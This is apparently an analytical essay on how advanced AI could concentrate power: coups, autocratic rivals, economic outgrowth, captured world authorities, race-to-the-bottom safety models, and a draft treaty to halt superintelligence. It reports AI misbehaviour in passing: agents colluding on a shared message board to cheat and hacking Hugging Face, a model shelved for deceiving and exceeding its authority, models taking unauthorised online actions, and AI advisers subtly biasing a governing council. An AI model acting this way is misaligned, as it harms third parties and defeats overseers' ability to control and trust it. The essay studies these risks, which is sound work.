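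A more basic problem with relying on loyal AI is that solving alignment would also give a would-be dictator a reliable workforce. *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* discusses a possible exception, an AI that refuses any order to violate people's civil liberties. Even then, a small group would decide how to train it. Requiring that group to publish the rules it trains the AI to follow would make it easier to watch, but somebody would still have to check that those were the rules it actually used.

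### An autocracy overtaking the democracies

An autocrat wouldn't need a coup, because he already commands the army, faces few checks and could probably take direct control of his country's AI companies. But he lacks the lead in AI. IANS reported in July that China's DeepSeek trailed the leading American companies by eight months.

An autocrat might close the gap with the democracies by stealing research, spending heavily, finding a different technical approach, or using AI in industry and the army faster than they do. The democracies would presumably respond with better security, more investment and tighter export controls. Torges gives a 2–10% chance that an autocracy overtakes the democracies and its leaders end up in control of the future, which makes this the other of the two routes he considers most likely.

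The danger may be greater if AI develops slowly. Building robots and factories on a huge scale would favor countries that save a lot and regulate little, and Torges expects autocracies to have the advantage in both. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss whether an autocracy could lose the race to AGI and still become dominant in industry. If so, democracies' lead in AI models would be poor protection unless they could also build robots and factories quickly.

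### One country outgrowing the rest

A country might be able to rule the world without fighting anyone if its economy became large enough. Tom Davidson explores this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Once AI and robots can do all work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which produce more output, and so on. Growth would then speed up as an economy got bigger, so a large economy would pull away from a small one. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth this much.

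In the simplest version of his model, a country that starts with output *Y*<sub>0</sub> has output *Y*<sub>0</sub>/(1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*) at time *t*, where *k* is a constant. If two economies that don't trade with each other start with 60% and 40% of world output, the larger one's output becomes infinite at a certain date. That can't happen, but the formula may describe growth reasonably well until physical limits take over. The larger economy's share of world output rises to 67% halfway to that date, 86% when nine-tenths of the time has passed, and 98% when 99% has.

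Trade makes this harder, because countries that trade freely grow together as one bloc. The United States has about 25% of world output, so a bloc of all other countries, with 75%, would outgrow it. A country therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could plausibly take the United States above half, and the United States and its allies together are already above it. He also accepts that no country can make everything it needs. A sudden end to trade might temporarily cut output everywhere to a third, though an economy that doubled every year would recover in less than two years.

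The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that technology spreads. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies would make a lot of money by helping, for example, German manufacturers build robots, and those robots would build more robots in Germany. A government that wanted its country to outgrow the rest of the world would have to ban its own companies from making many of their most profitable sales. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow everyone else, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself.

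Davidson thinks the most likely version is a coalition of America and its allies that extends today's export controls on chips to outgrow the autocracies. This is uncomfortably close to Amodei's plan, though Amodei wants the coalition to admit anyone who meets its standards. Members might also worry about being outgrown in turn. If 51 of 100 equal partners could outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 could later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold the coalition together, which seems right while it still has enemies but less certain after that.

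### A deal between the strongest leaders

If no country could dominate the others, the leaders of the strongest might agree to rule the world together. Torges adds this route to those in earlier work. AI could make such a deal last longer. Each side's AI systems might enforce it, as MacAskill suggested for treaties in general, and leaders with a loyal AI workforce would not need their own people's consent.

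The main obstacle to an agreement between leaders is trust. Hitler and Stalin agreed to divide eastern Europe between them in August 1939, but Hitler invaded the Soviet Union 22 months later. Each leader would also need a secure hold on his own country, since a democratic successor could abandon the agreement.

Early on, such a deal might be hard to tell from successful arms control, because in both cases the leaders of rival powers agree to inspect and restrain each other. Other countries and the leaders' own citizens should probably check whether the terms are public and whether voters and legislatures can still replace the people who signed them.

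### Capture of a world authority

There is already some demand for a common authority. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Britain plans to use its G20 presidency to broker a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). A body that can only publish test results doesn't threaten anyone's freedom. The danger would come from a later body that controlled the supply of chips, ran the most capable AI itself, or could use force.

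A company could capture such a body by supplying its AI. 80,000 Hours gives a fictional example in which a national council directs all American AI development. A company called Apex gets three of the nine seats and also provides the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. The advisers subtly favour Apex, and less advanced AI can't detect the bias. Eventually the executives of two companies make every important decision, though nobody has staged a coup. An international council could be captured in the same way, and this might be even harder to correct because there would be no comparable foreign body with different advisers to notice the problem.

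An authority that members joined voluntarily can also come to rule them by force without any outsider capturing it. In 478 BCE, Greek cities formed the Delian League, led by Athens, to defend themselves against Persia. Most members came to pay Athens for protection instead of providing ships, so Athens ended up with nearly all the navy. When Naxos and later Thasos tried to leave, Athens forced them to stay, and by 454 it had moved the common treasury to its own city. The voluntary alliance had become an empire within a generation. It fell because Sparta, an outside rival, defeated Athens in 404, but a world authority that became an empire would have no outside rival.

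AI would make both kinds of failure easier by reducing the number of officials, inspectors and soldiers who could refuse to go along. But states would first have to create a powerful authority, which most great powers have little wish to do. Athens became dominant because its allies let it have the ships. States could guard against a similar outcome by keeping their own armies, dividing the authority's computers among several countries and giving it only the power to withhold permission.

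### How Torges reached 23%

Torges estimates about a 23% chance that a group of fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and developers solve alignment in time. A group counts as in control if it can choose civilisation's long-run direction and nobody can remove it. This includes a group that sets the goals of the AI systems running the world and then steps back.

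He used his own judgement and a simple model to set a range for each route, then added up the midpoints. For example, the range for an autocracy overtaking the democracies is 2–10%, which contributes 6 points. The midpoints can be added because two separate groups can't both end up in sole control. But the model's inputs are guesses, and a midpoint is too high if the lower values in the range are more likely. He says the true total could reasonably be a few points lower.

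Most of the routes also depend on one country gaining a decisive strategic advantage, and Torges puts the chance of that at about 70%. The exception is the deal between leaders, which would not require one country to dominate the rest. Torges is unsure about the 70%, so it is worth checking how the estimates would change if the right figure were 35%.

All the other routes would then be half as likely. The deal can contribute at most about 6 points, since the autocratic route contributes 6 and is one of the two largest. If the deal contributed nothing, halving this guess would cut the total from 23% to 11.5%. If it contributed the full 6 points, the other 17 would fall to 8.5, for a total of 14.5%. The fall might be smaller, because leaders who couldn't dominate one another would have more reason to make a deal.

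On the same numbers, the 23% leaves out many of the worlds in which one country could dominate all the others. If the chance of such an advantage is 70%, and the routes that need it contribute 17 to 23 points, there is about a 50% chance that a country gains the advantage but control doesn't fall to a group of fewer than 25 people. The country might never use its advantage. But these cases also include a country that keeps its own elections while ruling everyone else, and rule by a party with a few hundred powerful members, which people in other countries might find little better than rule by fewer than 25.

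Torges leaves out terrorist groups, individual officers and international organisations because he considers them less likely to take over. Including all the other routes might raise the total to around 25%. He also excludes scenarios where power concentrates without anyone deliberately seizing it.

### Other estimates

The 23% assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved in time. Suppose, to use invented figures, that superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century and that, if it does, alignment has a 60% chance of being solved in time. The unconditional chance of rule by a small group would then be about 11%. That includes any cases in which the group rules well. If half of such groups were totalitarian, the chance of totalitarian rule by a small group would be about 5.5%.

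That is close to Caplan's 5% for a thousand-year totalitarian world government. The agreement means very little, because Caplan made his guess in 2008 for entirely different reasons, but it shows that 23% and 5% can both be reasonable, since they answer different questions.

Two other estimates are harder to compare. Davidson, interviewed for *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, gave perhaps a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion within five years. An explosion would make several of the routes more likely but would not by itself put anyone in charge. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* forecast, told Rodriguez he saw a 25–30% chance of a good future in which countries coordinate on AI and decide its values democratically. By default he expects misaligned AI to take over, an outcome Torges assumes will not happen.

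That assumption may leave out a connection between the two dangers. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust AI with enormous power while being unable to use other people to check it. An AI with its own goals could then easily take over. If this is right, some attempts at human rule would end in rule by AI, and the 23% would not include them.

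### Reasons for doubt

One argument against a takeover by a single group is that AI capabilities spread quickly. Davidson mentions that OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance improved with computing power. 80,000 Hours gives other reasons why power might stay divided. An intelligence explosion might never happen or might fizzle out, which would let laggards catch up. Cheaper ways of building advanced models could increase the number of leading companies, and competition could keep good AI available to everyone. Nearly all powerful people would also lose out if a rival took over, so they have a strong motive to prevent it.

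An eight-month gap between the leading countries gives some support to this view, but how much a gap matters depends on the speed of progress. If AI capability doubles every eight months, a developer eight months behind has half the leader's capability. If it doubles every month, the same developer has 1/256 of it.

The spread of technology might also slow down. A comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that once AI does all the research, no human will know the important secrets, so nobody will be able to leak them and spies will have no research jobs to take. This is plausible for research inside a data centre, but less so for robots and factories, which rivals can buy, take apart and copy.

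So the sceptics have a good case against being confident that any particular takeover will happen, but a weaker one against taking the danger seriously. A 70% chance that some country gains a decisive advantage does look rather high. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the breakdown of democratic institutions as a tail risk (an unlikely but very bad outcome), but still thinks it has received too little attention.

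Power may not stay widely spread even if nobody seizes it. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, governments would have less reason to care whether their citizens were healthy or productive. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose their influence in this way.

### Rivalry and common authority as sources of the risk

On Torges's figures, most of the risk comes from rivalry that one side wins. Between 17 and 23 of his 23 points require one country to gain a decisive advantage over the others. Up to 6 come from a deal between leaders, which is cooperation but hardly a common authority. The remaining 2 points or so cover everything he left out, including international organisations, terrorists and rogue officers.

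Rivalry also makes coups at home easier. Davidson and his co-authors warn that military competition could lead governments to deploy autonomous weapons without proper safeguards, and Katzke and Futerman made a similar point about secrecy. But rivals could also stop one country from dominating, and without them the chance of that happening would presumably be higher than 70%. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests spreading data centres and chip-making across several democracies, which would rely on the same protection without creating any new authority.

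The figure for international organisations is small partly because nobody expects states to create a strong world authority, so it doesn't show that such an authority would be safe. If there were a 5% chance that states created one and a 20% chance that a small group then captured it, capture would add only one percentage point to the total. But a government deciding whether to create the authority would have to consider the full 20%.

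That decision depends on how much the authority would reduce the other risks. If it halved the chance that any country gains a decisive advantage, it would remove between 8.5 and 11.5 points of risk. On this measure alone, it would be worth creating if the chance of it ending up under a small group's permanent control were lower than that. An agency that could only stop dangerous projects might well meet this condition. One that held the world's only superintelligence would need far better safeguards, because whoever captured it would already have the decisive advantage.

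## What unchecked rivalry costs

Unchecked rivalry could end badly in ways other than rule by a small group. States and companies might neglect safety and cause a disaster, go to war to stop a rival from winning, or replace so many people with AI that the public loses its influence. A rivalry that avoided all of these outcomes could still end in lock-in.

### Cutting safety to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety competitors would give up in a race to build the first powerful AI. In their model, each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 70% chance the AI works and a 30% chance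 of disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams both know that one of them leads by 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the follower can win only by setting its own level just below *s* − 0.2. Winning that way is worth about *s* − 0.2 to the follower on average, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity. The follower will hold back if letting the leader win is worth at least as much as winning, which means that *s* can be no higher than 0.2/*e*. So the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%.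 At an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, and the risk is 60%.

Halving the enmity therefore reduces the risk as much as doubling the lead. Someone who expects a rival to impose a permanent tyranny has an enmity close to 1, so the fear of lock-in, even when justified, makes a disaster more likely. The model also partly supports Amodei's wish for a longer lead, but only if gaining it doesn't make the rival much more hostile. If export controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also the enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, the risk would rise from 60% to 67%.

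Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for the average risk before anyone knows how large the lead will be. These are some results at an enmity of 1:

| Teams | Do they know everyone's capability? | Risk if skill and caution matter equally | Risk if skill matters four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | Yes | 67% | 23% |
| 5 | No, not even their own | 80% | 20% |
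| 5 | Yes | 83% | 45% |

Here "skill" means the largest possible gap in capability, and "caution" means the gap between full safety and none. Predictably, extra teams add risk, and cutting corners is less tempting when it gains little. The effect of information is more surprising, because the two best teams are often close together, and a leader that knows its rival is just behind has to give up nearly all its precautions.

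This result counts against having rivals inspect each other's AI projects. But it depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. If a small lead only slightly improved a team's chances, rivals who learned that they were far apart might compete less, and information could make the race safer. The model also leaves out agreements between rivals, which would be very hard to reach without inspection.

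Making the technology safer may not help much either, as Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) argue in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states can each use a cautious version of a military AI, with a 5% risk of disaster, or a more powerful version with a 30% risk. At 30%, neither dares to use the powerful version. Researchers then cut its risk to 15%. Both states decide that it is now worth using, so the risk of disaster rises from 5% to 15%. Cutting the powerful version's risk to 2% would have made everyone safer. The problem arises only when states are still avoiding the riskiest technology, because any improvement helps if they already use it.

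Stafford and colleagues also find that a state far behind has little reason to cut corners on safety, because doing so probably wouldn't win it the race. A hostile state close behind has a real chance of winning if it cuts corners, and it would behave more safely if it caught up. So if relations between the United States and China were bad enough, a Chinese lag of several months could be more dangerous than a tie or a lag of several years.

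*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which players deploy as if there were no risk, however large the danger. If American leaders are certain that China will soon launch a system with a 30% risk of disaster, launching their own system first, at the same risk, makes a disaster no more likely and no worse, so the size of the disaster has no effect on their decision. It would have a very large effect if they thought that China would wait as long as they did, so a great deal depends on whether one side's restraint changes what the other does.

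### How well the race models fit 2026

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines an actor as racing if its main aim in developing frontier AI is to go faster so that it reaches AGI before others. Such an actor would avoid any rule or promise that slowed it down, and would try to slow its competitors. The leading AI companies have behaved like this some of the time.

According to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), around 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate test environments used a shared message board to try to cheat on their task, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face to steal the answers. One OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May. Another team found more evidence on 27 June, and an outage on the board set off a security investigation on 5 July. The agents hacked Hugging Face on 11 July, and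 OpenAI took another week to work out what was going on.

The known facts don't establish that haste caused so many warnings to be missed, though it is an obvious explanation. An organisation without competitors can be just as careless. Soviet engineers discovered in 1983 that inserting the control rods of a certain type of reactor could briefly increase its power, and the state left the flaw in place until Chernobyl exploded three years later. OpenAI's own explanation, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, is that its models had turned to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". So the incident is better evidence that advanced AI is dangerous than that competition made it dangerous.

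The lack of a common authority affected the inquiry more clearly. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was the work of two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI chose them, gave them six days and let them examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. They had no access to the unreleased model that ran 95% of the agents.

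OpenAI then slowed down, which counts against the simplest version of the racing account. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, it cited the attack and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. It had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, and Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that its largest planned run was still on hold. Its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the systems it watched, according to Liu (2026), in the Chinese outlet Yicai. OpenAI took these precautions while investors were complaining that it was falling behind. Its second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion for Anthropic. This differs from the model by Armstrong and his co-authors,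 in which a team with no lead takes no precautions.

What came next looks more like a race. Jackson and Ford criticised Anthropic for failing to respond to the pause. In September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, then two more models within weeks, a pace Gangwar (2026) called "breakneck" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Slowing some of its training may therefore have been less of a sacrifice than it appeared.

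The best evidence against the racing account is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it confirmed on 28 September. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within its authority and one of reporting what it had done. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and gave up whatever it would have earned.

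But customers have reason to avoid an AI that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. In the race models, precautions only slow a team down, but a company selling to the public can lose business by neglecting them. This incentive is much weaker when the harm falls on strangers, or when a company uses a model only for its own research, as it did with the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

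The companies' statements suggest that they would prefer to slow down together. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, and Amodei proposed his own plan the same month. Such statements are easy to make, but they are what one would expect from competitors who each want to hold back if the others do. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that American antitrust law might prevent such an agreement, so the companies may need a government's help to stop competing at the expense of safety, even if they all want to.

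### War to stop a rival from winning

Katzke and Futerman warn that rivals might attack an American superintelligence project. This would be an example of an old problem, preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects to be weaker later. The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why negotiation may not prevent such a war. The rising state can promise to be generous once it is stronger, but nothing will force it to keep the promise.

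Suppose a state has a 60% chance of winning a war today, and fighting would do it damage equal to a fifth of what is at stake. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.2, or 0.4 of what is at stake. If the state expects to keep only 0.05 once its rival has a decisive strategic advantage, it will prefer to fight now. If nuclear weapons raised the damage to nine-tenths, fighting would be worth −0.3, and giving in would be better. But leaders who thought giving in meant permanent subjection might value it at well below −0.3, and even a nuclear war could then seem worth the risk.

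The historical record is moderately reassuring about preventive war between great powers. In 1914 some German generals wanted war soon because they expected Russia to be too strong by about 1917. Since 1945, though, most preventive attacks have been on weaker countries without nuclear weapons. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, after which Iraq began a larger programme in secret, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 but decided against it. No nuclear-armed state has yet believed that a rival was about to make its own weapons useless, so this record may be a poor guide to a race for superintelligence.

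A world authority could make a rising state's promises more believable, but some danger would remain because the authority might have to attack a state that defied it.

Competition could also cause a war that nobody wanted. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. A government that expects its enemy's AI to act within seconds has a strong reason to remove people like Petrov from the decision.

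### Losing influence without losing a war

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues extend this worry to the whole of society. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI filled these roles better and more cheaply, each institution could keep growing while becoming less responsive to what people wanted, even if no AI rebelled or planned a takeover.

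The changes could also reinforce one another. Companies that no longer depended on workers could use their wealth to change the law, and a culture produced mostly by AI could lead people to believe that the new arrangements were good for them. Voters and consumers would still have formal powers but would find them harder to use.

Rivalry matters because anyone who refuses to take part loses ground to those who do. Suppose two countries start with equal economies that would each grow 12% a year, but one keeps people in charge of important work and so grows 10% a year instead. After 30 years, its economy would be 58% as large as the other's. A government might accept this if it felt safe, but probably not if it feared invasion.

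Some historical evidence supports the idea that states give rights to people they need. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and many women in 1918, after relying on them to work and fight in the First World War. But a state can still serve its people when it doesn't need their taxes. Norway has stayed democratic and shared its oil wealth widely, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. Countries that became democratic before AI might do the same, as long as their institutions could survive without the public bargaining power that helped create them.

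When the paper appeared, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, replied that he doubted people would lose control in this way if developers could align each AI system with its user at little extra cost. He argued that people could own the AI systems, or shares in the companies that ran them, and could ask the systems for honest advice and tell them to protect their interests. He was more worried that a few people would use AI to take power from everyone else.

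This reply is strong against the idea that everybody, including the rich and powerful, would drift into irrelevance without noticing, but it is weaker for people who own very little. Loyal AI also doesn't solve a collective problem. An honest AI adviser might correctly tell every manager to replace the staff because any company that kept them would go bankrupt. To keep their staff, the managers would need a law or an agreement that applied to their competitors too.

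A world authority could also let its people lose influence, but it could at least go slowly, since no rival would overtake it while it waited.

### Rivalry that ends in lock-in

A divided world may not stay divided, which weakens the argument for keeping it that way. Most of Torges's 23% estimate comes from a contest that one side wins, and even a small chance of a final victory matters over long periods. If there were a 10% chance each century that one power would permanently defeat all the others, the chance that the world would still be divided after 1,000 years would be only 35%.

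Advanced AI could also make the division between rival powers permanent. In 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed to divide the lands beyond Europe between them, but the treaty failed because the French, English and Dutch ignored it. Three blocs that controlled all advanced AI would face no such outsiders. If each bloc could defend itself perfectly, its rulers could also treat their people as they liked, as the rulers of Orwell's superstates did. Rivalry restrains rulers only while they have something to lose by governing badly, and the rulers of a bloc that nobody could invade, outgrow or leave would have very little to lose.

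Settling space could make a common decision permanently impossible. A signal takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way and 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, settlers in very distant galaxies would eventually be unable to contact one another. If MacAskill is right that sending the first spacecraft would take little energy, one group could start settling space before the rest of humanity had agreed on any rules. Its rivals would then have a reason to hurry too, so that they didn't lose the best places.

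Hanson would see this as an advantage, because no tyrant could rule settlements so far apart. But the same distances would protect a tyrant who ruled a single settlement, and nobody could rescue the people there. Nobody could enforce a ban on a weapon that could destroy settlements from afar, either, if such a weapon existed. So dispersal protects well against permanent tyranny over everyone, but it could make many smaller tyrannies permanent.

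### What rivalry has done well

The historian Walter Scheidel makes an impressive case for a divided world in *Escape from Rome* (2019). The Roman Empire ruled roughly four-fifths of Europe's population at its height, and no later ruler held more than about a fifth for long, whereas China reunited repeatedly. Scheidel argues that Europe's failure to rebuild the empire made modern economic growth possible. Rulers who feared their neighbours had to bargain with merchants, cities and parliaments for money, and no single ruler could suppress a new idea everywhere.

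For example, Columbus failed to persuade the king of Portugal to pay for his voyage, so he tried Spain. The Ming emperors of China sent out fleets much larger than his in the early fifteenth century, but after the court ended the voyages in 1433, the captains had no other Chinese ruler to turn to.

Dissenters benefited too. The Inquisition had forbidden Galileo to publish, but a printer in the Dutch city of Leiden brought out his last great book in 1638. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in France in 1685, many Protestants fled to England, Prussia and the Netherlands, taking their skills with them. This protection depended on other countries letting people in. In 1939 Cuba, the United States and Canada turned away the *St. Louis*, a ship carrying more than 900 Jewish refugees from Germany.

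Division can't be the whole explanation for Europe's growth, since South-East Asia was also divided for most of its history and did not industrialise first. Competition did not always lead to freedom either, as Prussia and Russia responded to dangerous neighbours by building large armies and binding peasants more tightly to the land. The wars were also terrible, and Germany may have lost a fifth or more of its people in the Thirty Years' War. Europe could recover because its armies couldn't destroy the whole continent within hours. Scheidel's history is strong evidence that having many centres of power can be valuable, but only while none of them can destroy all the others.

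The most important benefit of competition in AI today is probably that it produces independent attempts at hard problems. If five groups independently tried different ways of aligning AI and each had a 20% chance of success, there would be a 67% chance that at least one succeeded. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* adds that competition could keep the American AI industry from becoming a "digital monoculture" and make the country more resilient to technological surprises.

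For this to work, the attempts have to differ substantially, and the groups that fail must not cause a catastrophe before the others can learn from the one that succeeds. Competitors that copy one another's methods, or keep their safety research secret, lose much of the benefit. Groups can keep this benefit without racing, because five of them could still try five approaches under a shared limit on the pace of development. Independent judges are useful for the same reason, and a country can examine another's models without building a rival to them. In August, Liu reports, a British government institute announced that new models from two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during its tests.

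## How much authority does preventing catastrophe need?

Whether the world has to choose between unchecked rivalry and an authority that watches everyone depends largely on how many people, chips and sites can produce a dangerous AI system, because an enforcer has to watch all of them. The world would not face that choice if governments could prevent a catastrophe by inspecting a few hundred buildings, but it might if anyone with an ordinary computer could cause one.

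Suppose, with invented numbers, that each place able to build such a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of secretly trying. With 100 places, someone tries about once a century, and inspectors who catch 90% of attempts let one through about every thousand years. With 100 million places, there are about 10,000 attempts a year, and inspectors could miss only one in ten million to match that record. This kind of problem led Bostrom to consider preventive policing of everyone.

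### From data centres to ordinary computers

Training the most advanced AI is still close to the easy end of this range. Barnett explains in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips. Buildings that hold 100,000 are hard to hide because they are enormous and use a great deal of electricity. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues think intelligence services could probably also find sites with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

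Running a finished model is much easier than training one. Barnett notes that a model trained on tens of thousands of chips can run on just a few, and that the files of the top publicly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an external hard drive. If someone trained a dangerous model and its files leaked, inspectors would have to watch far more places. Stopping people from training such a model is therefore far less intrusive than stopping them from using it afterwards.

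### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

Scher, Barnett and their co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty is probably the most detailed plan for preventing superintelligence without a world government. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress in general AI, perhaps for decades, while people kept using existing systems.

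The main limits are on training, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> | No oversight |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> | The developer reports its code and data in advance, uses only approved methods, and waits for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| More than 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

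The upper limit is strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about three times as many operations as the limit would allow. A separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> operations would apply to further training of existing models.

To enforce these limits, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and move it into a registered facility. Companies could still own their chips and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so smaller clusters seemed fairly safe to leave alone.

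Governments would look for hidden chips through sales records, satellite images, electricity use and interviews with technicians, and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory, which is feasible because so few companies make them. At registered sites, they could install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the work operators reported. With 2025 methods, training required chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model did, so slow cables between chips could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

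Limits on chips would not be enough, though, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed falls to a third each year. To give the same protection, the 16-chip limit would have to drop to about five chips after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. Barnett mentions estimates as high as a sixtyfold improvement each year, which would bring the limit below one chip within a year.

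The coalition would therefore ban research that made general AI more capable or more efficient. Officials would interview former researchers, keep track of where they worked, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The leading AI companies had roughly 5,000 researchers in 2025, so this is far from watching everyone. But it would be a serious loss of freedom for those people, and the authority would police ideas as well as machines. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but defend it as the only way to make the halt last.

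### Who would enforce it

An Executive Council would govern the coalition. The United States and China would be the council's only initial members, and each could veto any decision. A technical body would handle day-to-day work, and its director could serve at most two four-year terms. The director could tighten some limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

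A country suspected of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The council could then order an inspection, which the country would have to allow within 24 hours, and could call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. These could target countries that had never signed. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and could not annex territory or change the government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

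These rules would affect the two leading powers very differently from everyone else. Surprise inspections need the council's unanimous approval, so either the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Each would then have to rely on its spies and the threat of attack, an arrangement close to Hendrycks's Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, but with better information.

For most other countries, the coalition would be much more like a world authority. The treaty would have no expiry date, and the two council members could amend it without anyone else's vote. A country could leave after a year's notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and could still be attacked if it resumed dangerous work.

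Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but think the present course is more dangerous because one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. This is a good answer while the ban lasts. Two governments that share the power to inspect data centres do not have a decisive strategic advantage over the world, and the ban is meant to stop anyone from getting one through AI.

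Scher and colleagues have a weaker answer for what happens when the ban ends. They would lift it once researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems, and suggest that a globally monitored project might then develop advanced AI. Whoever ran that project could control both a worldwide inspection system and the first superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders "may also wish" to require a solution to the concentration of power before lifting the ban, but given that risk, it should be a firm condition.

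### What would make restraint harder

Barnett's paper asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. He thinks they could still reverse some unhelpful changes, such as the growing political influence of AI companies or the refusal of states to accept inspectors. Others would be difficult to reverse:

- Smugglers and legitimate buyers could spread chips too widely for anyone to trace.
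- Developers could learn to divide a large training run among many small, unmonitored sites.
- Economies could come to depend on continued progress in AI.
- More countries could become important developers, so that an agreement between the United States and China no longer covered enough of the world.

Barnett considers it almost impossible to reverse the discovery of more efficient methods or the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. Nobody can make researchers forget an algorithm. There is also no reliable way to prove that every copy of a model is gone, so a government that had deleted every copy could not prove it to a suspicious rival. If a dangerous model could also copy itself from server to server, stopping it might be even harder. Barnett cites a RAND report that examined measures as extreme as shutting down the global internet, and warns that even these might fail.

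He thinks nobody can tell in advance where the points of no return are, so governments should prepare early. They could trace existing chips, require new ones to report their location, limit exports of chip-making equipment and encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips.

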